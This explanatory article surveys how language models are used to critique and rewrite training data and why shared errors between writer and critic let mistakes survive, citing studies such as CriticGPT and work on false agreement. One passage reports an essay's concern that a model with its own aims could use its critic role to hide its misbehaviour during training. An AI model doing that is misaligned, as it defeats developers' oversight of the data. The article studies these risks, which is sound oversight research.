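# Using AI to Critique and Rewrite Training Data: Does It Remove Errors or Hide Them?

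## How models critique and rewrite training data, and how errors can survive

A large language model is a program that produces text after learning from a very large number of examples. Developers increasingly use other language models to help prepare those examples. One model, the critic, reads a training example and states what is wrong with it. The same model or another one then writes a new version, called a revision. Rewriter is a broader term for any model that produces new versions of existing text, with or without a written critique. The practice is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. It can remove errors from the data, but it can also leave errors in data that is then treated as sound.

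### Training data and the limits of human checking

In pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model behaves, using far less data, such as questions paired with good answers. Anthropic (2026) describes the training of its Claude Sonnet 5.5 in roughly these terms and lists text generated by other models among the training data. Many developers also collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred, and train a preference model to predict those choices. They then reward the main model for answers that the preference model scores highly, so a mistake in the comparisons becomes part of what the main model is trained to produce.

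People cannot read all of a model's training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A full-time reader at 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 years to read it, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

People also miss errors in the data they do read. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase or every factual mistake in a long essay, and warns that models trained on human judgements may learn to produce the errors their judges overlook. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues audited samples from two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found about 42% of the translations wrong in each. The creators of MALLS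 had declared its test items human-checked. The auditors, two researchers trained in logic, at first disagreed about whether a translation was correct in 7% to 9% of cases.

### Three uses of a critic

In the most cautious arrangement, the model points out possible faults and a person decides what to do about them. When OpenAI gave people model-written critiques of summaries that contained a deliberate, subtle flaw, the share who spotted the flaw rose from 27% to 45%, so more than half still missed it. Brunello and colleagues used a model to choose which translations reviewers should check first. The model seldom rejected a correct translation (about 3% of the time on one dataset), so its rejections were a good place to start, and it also proposed replacements. With this help, a dataset could reach 90% accuracy after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of its entries, compared with more than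 76% for unguided review. The method is weakest on entries the model wrongly accepts, because reviewers check those last.

In filtering, a model rather than a person scores each example, and the developer keeps or discards it without editing it. Filtering cannot add false statements to the data, but it can remove good examples, and it may remove the hard ones first.

The third use is rewriting, which keeps the example but replaces some or all of its text. *RESCUE* (2026), a project on repairing reasoning errors in language models, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to correct only the faulty step in a worked solution and whatever followed from it. Other rewriters restate whole documents. The developer then trains a student model on the rewritten version, without giving it access to the original.

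Yu and Luo (2026), in *CaDO*, tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as both a filter and a rewriter on the same data. The examples were questions about cause and effect, such as whether eating citrus lowers the chance of scurvy given certain probabilities. Yu and Luo planted defects that made 1,080 of the 3,599 examples wrong, so they knew which ones were wrong. As a filter, the model answered each question without seeing the label, and the system dropped every example where the answer and the label disagreed. This reduced wrong labels from 30% of the data to 8.9%, but it also removed 164 correct examples. When the same model acted as a judge that could keep, fix or drop each example, wrong labels fell to 8.1%. The judge corrected 714 wrong labels, which kept hundreds of examples that a filter would have lost, but it dropped 280 correct examples and changed 77 correct labels to wrong ones.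 Yu and Luo note that the judge had itself answered all 77 of those questions wrongly.

### From draft to revision, and four ways to fail

In an invented example of the process, the task is to find the full price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The draft answer adds 20% of £80, which is £16, to get £96. The critic points out that the shop took the discount off the full price, so £80 must be 80% of the answer. The reviser divides 80 by 0.8 and gets the correct price, £100.

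The coat example also shows four ways the process can fail. The critic may miss an error because it makes the same mistake as the draft and also gets £96. It may raise a false alarm by objecting to a correct draft of £100. It may diagnose the fault correctly, only for the reviser to make a bad repair by dividing by 0.2 and writing £400. Finally, the rewrite may damage a good example by changing a correct £100 to £96. This usually follows a false alarm, but a rewriter working without a critique can also garble a correct figure while rephrasing the sentence around it.

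A reviewer's false alarms should be counted separately from the damage they cause, because a reviser may not act on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one model solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and various reviewers accepted or rejected its solutions. When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 85% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones. A reviewer from a different model family rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. In 15 of the self-reviewer's 18 false alarms, the model returned the same correct answer despite the objection. In the other three, it followed the objection and its answer became wrong. The damage was low only because the model usually kept its answer, and a reviser that followed objections more often would have turned more correct answers into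 wrong ones.

In other cases, models do act on the criticism, even when it is wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models reviewing their own answers made 342 of them worse and 233 better, and 69.6% of the answers that got worse did so after the model criticized something correct. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) also suggests that the diagnosis is a source of errors. When a language model diagnosed faults in formal specifications, the repairs broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, more than they fixed. When a rule-based tool made the diagnosis, the repairs broke 1.3%.

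A better critic does not make the editing model better at repairs. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images, where a critic compares a generated picture with the request and an editing model carries out the critic's instructions. The researchers replaced the critic with correct instructions compiled from the benchmark's own record of what was wrong in each picture. The editor still failed to repair 61% of the faulty images. Text is easier to edit than images, so this failure rate should not carry over to text. But finding an error and fixing it are different abilities there too, and a single before-and-after score combines the two.

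### When the data improve and the errors disappear from view

A hidden error is one that the process left in the data or added to it, and that the check in use does not flag. A different check may easily flag the same error.

The following numbers are invented. A dataset holds 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are wrong. The critic catches 600 of these, and the reviser fixes 480. The critic also flags 1,350 of the 9,000 good examples, and rewriting breaks 135 of them.

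| At the start | What the process does | Examples | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Critic misses the error | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong | Critic catches it, repair fails | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Critic catches it, repair works | 480 | 0 |
| Good | Critic leaves it alone | 7,650 | 0 |
| Good | False alarm, rewrite still correct | 1,215 | 0 |
| Good | False alarm, rewrite breaks it | 135 | 135 |
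| **Total** | | **10,000** | **655** |

The data now contain 655 errors instead of 1,000, a reduction of about a third. Suppose the developer runs the same critic again, and it accepts its own revisions along with everything it passed the first time. It will report no errors, so a developer who looks only at that report will conclude that the dataset is free of errors even though 655 remain.

The errors are also unevenly spread. Of the 1,950 rewritten examples, 255 (13%) are wrong, compared with 5% of the examples that the critic left alone. If the developer had discarded everything the critic flagged instead of rewriting it, 8,050 examples would remain, 400 of them wrong. The error rate would be lower (5.0% instead of 6.6%), but the set would have lost 1,350 good examples.

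Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, tested a more realistic case than a critic that accepts every one of its own revisions. A model revised wrong answers to questions about maps and places in response to a judge's criticism, and the same judge then checked the revisions. A language-model judge accepted 19 to 24 answers that were still wrong, depending on its prompt, while a checker that recomputes the answer by fixed rules accepted two. These were answers to test questions and nobody trained on them, but a training pipeline that relied on the language-model judge would have included them as corrected.

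Whether the total goes down at all depends on how dirty the data were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the accounting for models that revise their own answers, and it applies equally to a dataset. Let *w* be the share of examples that are wrong at the start, *r* the share of wrong ones that revision puts right, and *h* the share of good ones that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

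*w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *h*.

In the invented dataset, *r* is 48% and *h* is 1.5%, so the gain is 0.10 × 0.48 − 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.0345, or 345 fewer errors in 10,000 examples. If the same critic and reviser process a cleaner dataset of 10,000 examples with only 200 errors, they repair 96 and break 147 correct examples, leaving 251 errors. Repairs and new errors balance when about 3% of the original examples are wrong.

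In Zhang's measurements, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, corrected 35% of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems and spoiled 19% of its right ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, on a reading test, also corrected 35% but spoiled only 5%. Even so, the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the large one's fell by 1.1, because the small model had started with 17% of its answers right and the large one with 89%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports higher correction rates for two methods, which fixed 41% and 47% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% and 4.5% of right ones. According to the formula, even those rates raise accuracy only where more than about 16% and 9% of the answers, respectively, are wrong to begin with.

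Running the same critic again therefore helps less than it might seem to. The first pass leaves the data cleaner, but many of the remaining errors are ones the critic has already missed.

### The worry about amplification

*Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, an early forum essay, raised the concern that if a faulty model's judgements shape its own training data, further training may strengthen the fault. Several laboratories had by then begun to train models on feedback from models, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The essay traces this concern to older research on self-training, in which a classifier labels new data and then learns from the labels. Cozman and colleagues worked out in 2003 when this kind of learning helps and when it hurts, and Arazo and colleagues showed in 2020 that a naive version could make image classifiers worse, though there were ways to reduce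 the harm.

The most serious case in the essay was a model with its own aims that understood it was in training and used its role as critic to hide its misbehaviour. The essay favoured leaving the final judgement to a person, though it acknowledged that this would be slower and sometimes less accurate.

In response to its own worry, it also reported that experiments on language models had so far found more benefit than harm, though this might not last. That was fair on the evidence of the time, but it does not fully answer the objection. The invented dataset has 345 fewer errors after rewriting, but it still contains all 400 that the critic missed. If most of those are mistakes the critic would make itself, the student model is trained on a consistent pattern of errors, with fewer correct-looking alternatives to counter it than if the errors were random. The average quality of the whole dataset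 can rise even while this happens.

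## Theory and measurement of mistakes that two models share

How many errors a critic misses depends on how often it is wrong and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the data. If both models judge the same false claim to be true, the claim stays in the data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They give a formula for how often it happens and use it to test the common assumption that a critic from another model family will catch what the writer missed. A family is a line of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

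### The formula for false agreement

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims. One wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the other a share *p*₂. If their mistakes were independent, meaning that a mistake by one made a mistake by the other no more or less likely, the share that both accept would be *p*₁ × *p*₂. With error rates of 20% each, that share would be 4%.

In practice the mistakes tend to coincide. Write FA for the share of false claims that both models accept. The excess over chance, FA − *p*₁*p*₂, is the covariance of the two models' errors. Its size depends partly on how common the errors are, which makes it hard to compare between pairs of models. Dividing it by the standard deviation of each model's errors, which for a yes-or-no outcome is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), gives the correlation ρ. This is 0 when the errors are independent, and it reaches 1 when the two models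 accept exactly the same false claims. Rearranging gives the formula:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same claims. FA cannot exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, since two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. Models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both fail on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and on 5% if the less accurate model also made every error the other made.

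The table applies the formula to a writer that accepts 20% of false claims and four possible critics. The last column is 1 − FA/*p*₁, the share of the writer's errors that the critic would object to.

| Critic | Critic's error rate | ρ | False agreement | Writer's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Another family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |
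| Another family, less accurate | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% | 51% |

Halving the critic's error rate removes more than twice as much false agreement as changing families does. To match it through diversity alone, the correlation would have to fall from 0.36 to about 0.15. But halving an error rate is hard, and a fairer comparison is with a smaller improvement. Changing families removes about as much false agreement as cutting the critic's error rate from 20% to 15%. A developer could easily lose that benefit, because a critic from another family that is wrong 26% of the time is no better than the one it replaced (last row).

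The exposed share also limits the repair rate *r* in Zhang's accounting, because a reviser that acts only on critiques cannot fix an error the critic accepted. Gorbett and colleagues report a related figure, 1 − FA/min(*p*₁, *p*₂), which is the share of the *more accurate* model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. It averaged about 40% in their data, so about 60% of those errors went unchallenged.

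Both error rates in the formula refer only to false claims. A critic that rejected every claim would never agree with a false one, but it would be useless, so a developer has to count separately the true claims it rejects.

### Does a critic from another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights on claims from five datasets. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers measured each model's verdict both by the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and by training probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

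The family comparison used two types of probe. With the first, error correlation averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the second, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Cross-family false agreement was this high partly because two families each contained only one model, which was rather inaccurate and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Even without those families, false agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points with the first probe and did not fall with the second.

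Individual pairs differed far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors would have given slightly worse results than average. On simple facts, that pair shared 4.9% of false claims, compared with 4.0% for the average pair and 0.6% for the best. On questions about a passage, it shared 12.8%, compared with an average of 11.4% and a best of 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose additional mistakes outweighed the benefit of being different. Using probes instead of the models' answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

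Newer and larger models show a similarly small family effect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 recent models from nine providers. On a mixture of easier tests, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. A developer may have other reasons to change families, since experiments have not detected hidden traits passing to a student from a judge of another family. But family is a weak guide to which critic will catch the writer's errors. A better test would be to have each candidate critic judge a few hundred examples with known answers from the data in question, and count the errors it shares with the writer.

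### Better models make more similar mistakes

Measuring how similar two models are takes some care. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions however different they are, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

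similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On both of their multiple-choice tests, similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

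*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or an underlying design. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those other factors.

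This is consistent with the advice to choose an accurate critic, because two models can share fewer errors in total while sharing a larger fraction of the errors they make. Suppose that the writer and critic both improve from a 20% to a 10% error rate while their correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.6 (an invented figure). False agreement falls from 9.8% to 6.4%, so the data get better. But the critic now exposes only 36% of the writer's errors, down from 51%. As models improve, a critic could report fewer problems partly because it misses a larger share of those that remain.

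Shared errors also distort the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, and this effect was often stronger for models from its own developer. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A developer who uses an older or cheaper critic on a stronger model's output faces the same underrating, and the critic may replace good answers with its own mistakes, as the judge that Yu and Luo tested sometimes did.

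Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The problem is wider than a model's tendency to overrate its own output (self-bias), so barring models from judging themselves does not remove it.

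Similarity also mattered for training. In the same work, small models labelled data for 15 language tasks, and larger models then learned from the labels. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two models had differed most at the start. Differences in accuracy explained much of this pattern, but not all of it. These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its critic without also changing how capable it is.

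### Panels of judges

If one critic shares too many errors with the writer, a developer might use several and let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information, using a formula from survey statistics in which *k* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors:

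effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all fail together. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on a second dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Choosing judges from seven model families did little to help, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers.

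Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and on many items those people were divided. But on the items where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

A panel can nevertheless be useful for cleaning data. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check 12,726 machine-generated labels for shopping products, judging, for example, whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. These 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, much like Kohli's panel, yet their majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. A human expert decided the 1,416 cases where the vote contradicted the original label, which raised the estimated accuracy of the labels from 90.5% to 97.9%. An expert also reviewed 400 cases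 where the vote had agreed with the label and overturned 12, none of them from the 100 cases where all 21 judges had agreed. The result probably differs from Kohli's because a product description usually settles the question, while an ambiguous sentence does not. The estimates still imply that about 270 wrong labels, more than a fifth of the original errors, stayed in the data because the panel had agreed with them.

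Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a panel fail together. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Voting cannot recover the correct answers to these problems because no model gave them. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure.

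Repeated answers from a single model are no safer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was somewhat informative about correctness in every comparison Ding made, but less so for GPT-4.1 than for a smaller model whose answers varied more.

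Models can also share an interpretation that people reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students had gone wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but each scored only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. A developer who checked only the agreement between models would have overestimated how reliable the diagnoses were.

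### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All of these measurements need correct answers, which a developer cleaning a large dataset mostly lacks. Gorbett and colleagues propose a consistency check that doesn't need them. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and counting these cases gives a minimum for how often the models agree on a false claim.

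The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept that 61 is greater than 72 and reject that it is less, they are wrong but consistent. In an example from the same work, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The check finds the six and misses the other four. No analysis of the same verdicts could find those four, because the verdicts would be the same if the labels "true" and "false" were swapped on those pairs.

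The check found between 71% and 98% of shared errors in the models' ordinary answers, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this, the range fell to between 30% and 78%. For one type of probe, trained on both claims of each pair, the check found only 5% of shared errors on one dataset. A critic that has learned to be consistent could therefore pass the check while sharing many errors with the writer. The check also needs a clear opposite for each claim, which is easy to write for a comparison of two numbers but much harder for a paragraph of explanation.

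A developer can also have people review the tenth of accepted claims that the models were least sure about. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, about 23% of these claims were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. Ranking claims with a more accurate truth probe worked even better. It also outperformed a detector the researchers had trained specifically to find shared errors, which again favours accuracy over difference between models.

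### What changes when the critic reads the writer's reasoning

In the false-agreement experiments, each model judged fixed claims without seeing what the other had written. A critic often reads the writer's reasoning as well, and a persuasive argument can lead it into a mistake it would not have made alone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen model's answers to factual questions, 23% of which were right. When the same model judged these answers without the reasoning, it accepted 58% of them. When it could also read the reasoning, it accepted 88%. Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% without the reasoning and 19% with it. Claude's judgments were better overall with the reasoning, but it rejected more than two-fifths of the correct answers. When a stronger model had written the reasoning,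 all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

Judges can also overlook errors in the reasoning when the final answer is right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested this by planting a wrong number in the middle of worked mathematics solutions and leaving the correct final answer in place. Three judges accepted these solutions more than 90% of the time, about as often as the unaltered ones. When only the final answer was changed, acceptance fell to between 18% and 71%. When the wrong value was carried through the whole solution, so that the reasoning supported the wrong answer, two of the judges accepted the wrong answer more often than when only the final answer was changed. These errors matter because a student model trained on such solutions learns from the steps as well as the answer.

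A critic from a different model family may be more useful in this setting. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models that solved problems and checked each other's solutions. They measured how much more often an accepted solution was correct than a solution taken at random. The improvement was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This is compatible with the small family effect on fixed claims, since familiar-looking reasoning can mislead a critic only if the critic reads it. But part of the advantage may arise because a strong model that checks other families will often be checking weaker models, whose output has more room for improvement and whose mistakes are easier to spot. The improvement was larger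 in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

The formula also covers only whether the critic objects, not what the reviser does next. A revision can contain a new false claim that neither model has judged. If the developer keeps revising until the critic stops objecting, the process favours new errors that the critic accepts, so false agreement measured on the original claims may underestimate false agreement on the revised ones.

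## Tests of critics on data with known errors

It is easiest to count the errors a critic misses when the errors are already known. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this kind by researchers at OpenAI, who used human examples to train models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game.

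### Critics for summaries

Reviewers then listed every fault they could find in a summary, and some of them were shown up to eight model-written critiques. With this help they wrote about 50% more critiques. On summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help.

Reviewers could also have written more critiques simply by accepting the model's suggestions. To rule this out, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw and to record the flaw. Reviewers found 27% of these flaws without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote the summaries also judged every critique of them, and considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Reviewers were therefore about as accurate with help, but because they wrote more critiques, they also wrote more invalid ones,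 roughly 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without help.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect a flaw that it does not describe. They generated pairs of summaries and chose the better of each pair in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and the other used a person's judgement of how serious the fault stated in a written critique was. The model's estimate picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models had relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques. They also noted that a model might instead recognise the style of a careless human writer and mark the summary down without detecting any particular error. On tasks with exact answers, the gap appeared on a logic puzzle, but written critiques did better on addition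 and reading questions.

A model that detects more errors than it can explain will be more useful for filtering data than for rewriting it. Filtering requires only a score, but rewriting from a critique requires the critique to identify what is wrong.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

OpenAI next tried the idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer and comments on the lines it flags as faulty.

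Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code with deliberately inserted bugs. A contractor took code written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors could run an existing critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This pushed them towards bugs that were harder to find. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a preference model on these rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

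Planting a bug makes critiques easier to rank, because the contractor knows what a good critique should mention. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on newly planted bugs and on naturally occurring ones, which were ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier contractor had noticed. On the planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught far more of these bugs than people who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024),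 OpenAI's summary for general readers, gives 63% for a different comparison, between CriticGPT's critiques and ChatGPT's. Both figures are right, as the two comparisons had almost identical results.

The 63% measures how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques, not how many bugs it found, and they judged conciseness and general usefulness as well as accuracy. A person had already caught every one of the naturally occurring bugs, so these left out the most worrying kind of error, the kind people miss. The planted bugs were harder and more serious, but they were not typical of ChatGPT's mistakes, and this affected what CriticGPT learned. Before the researchers added a search step, it tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Developers who train a critic this way are therefore also choosing, perhaps unintentionally, which errors it will overlook.

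### Catching more bugs and inventing more

In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed this out, but several of its comments made minor points sound serious, such as a warning that opening files in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities. In a review of some encryption code, it described at least one fault that did not exist.

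A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of its preference-model score and a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than ChatGPT did, but many more than people did.

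McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training. Zhang's accounting partly answers this, because it shows that revision does more harm when the data are cleaner. In a dataset that is 98% correct, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point affects 49 times as many examples as raising the detection rate by one point, so a cautious critic is better unless the reviser ignores most false alarms.

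### Why people working with the critic invented fewer bugs

In the team condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and edited it. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but added new ones less often. Each comment identified a line and a supposed problem with it, which the contractor could check by running the code or looking up the manual. Finding a bug the critique had missed meant reading all the code. The contractors therefore removed many of the critic's false claims but did little about its omissions. Teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone, and their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

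Some false claims got past the contractors. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about a problem that the critic invented.

The study also tested more directly whether critiques lead people to the right label, with mostly negative results. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition programming problem, one of which passed the official tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. A stronger critic might have helped, since this one was an early version that produced only one critique per solution, whereas the researchers had generated many solutions to find a correct one. Still, catching more bugs on ordinary tasks did not lead to better judgements on difficult ones, where a developer would need the most help.

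### The audit of "flawless" training data

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's real training data, using only answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise, second reviewers who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

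These two groups are not comparable, because the 24% refers to answers that the critic had flagged and the 6% to "flawless" answers in general. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including all of the 6% that an unaided reviewer would mark down. An unaided reviewer would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers, so the critic's choice of answers could explain the whole difference. If the flagged answers were instead no worse than the rest, the whole difference would come from reading the critique.

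A reviewer may lower a rating after reading a critique because the critique points out a real fault, or because it persuades the reviewer that a good answer is bad. The audit recorded reviewers' ratings but did not independently check whether the faults were real, so it cannot separate these effects. The misleading-summaries test gives some reassurance, because help there did not lower the share of valid critiques. However, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews redirected expert programmers' attention. The programmers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

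A better audit would also have reviewers rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques, to measure how much of the difference comes from the critic's choice of answers. Auditors could measure persuasion by attaching false critiques to answers known to be good and counting how often the ratings fell.

The audit shows that a critic can direct people to bad examples in data that had already passed human review. But about three-quarters of the flagged answers kept a good rating or lost only a little. A pipeline that automatically rewrote every flagged answer would mostly have rewritten answers that people still thought were good.

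A more recent audit covered FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for testing AI systems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. Persuasion is a smaller worry here because a mathematician can work through a disputed problem. The audit does not measure how many errors both the models and the people missed.

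McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs with CriticGPT's help would improve the data and therefore the model trained on it, but they did not test the effect on the model. They noted that the assumption might fail because a critic may remove some human biases while introducing its own, and consistent biases in the labels could make training worse. Only training experiments can show whether this happens.

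### Is judging a critique easier than writing one?

If people struggle to check a model's work, they might still be able to check a critique of it, or a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first level, people answered the questions. At the second, other people read two of these answers and the reasoning behind them, then gave their own answer. At the third, people also read two of the second-level critiques before answering.

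Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the work required. A person at the third level could use two answers and two critiques, so the researchers compared the result with a majority vote that took about the same total effort.

| Examination | Answering alone | One critique | Vote among critiques, equal effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
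| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
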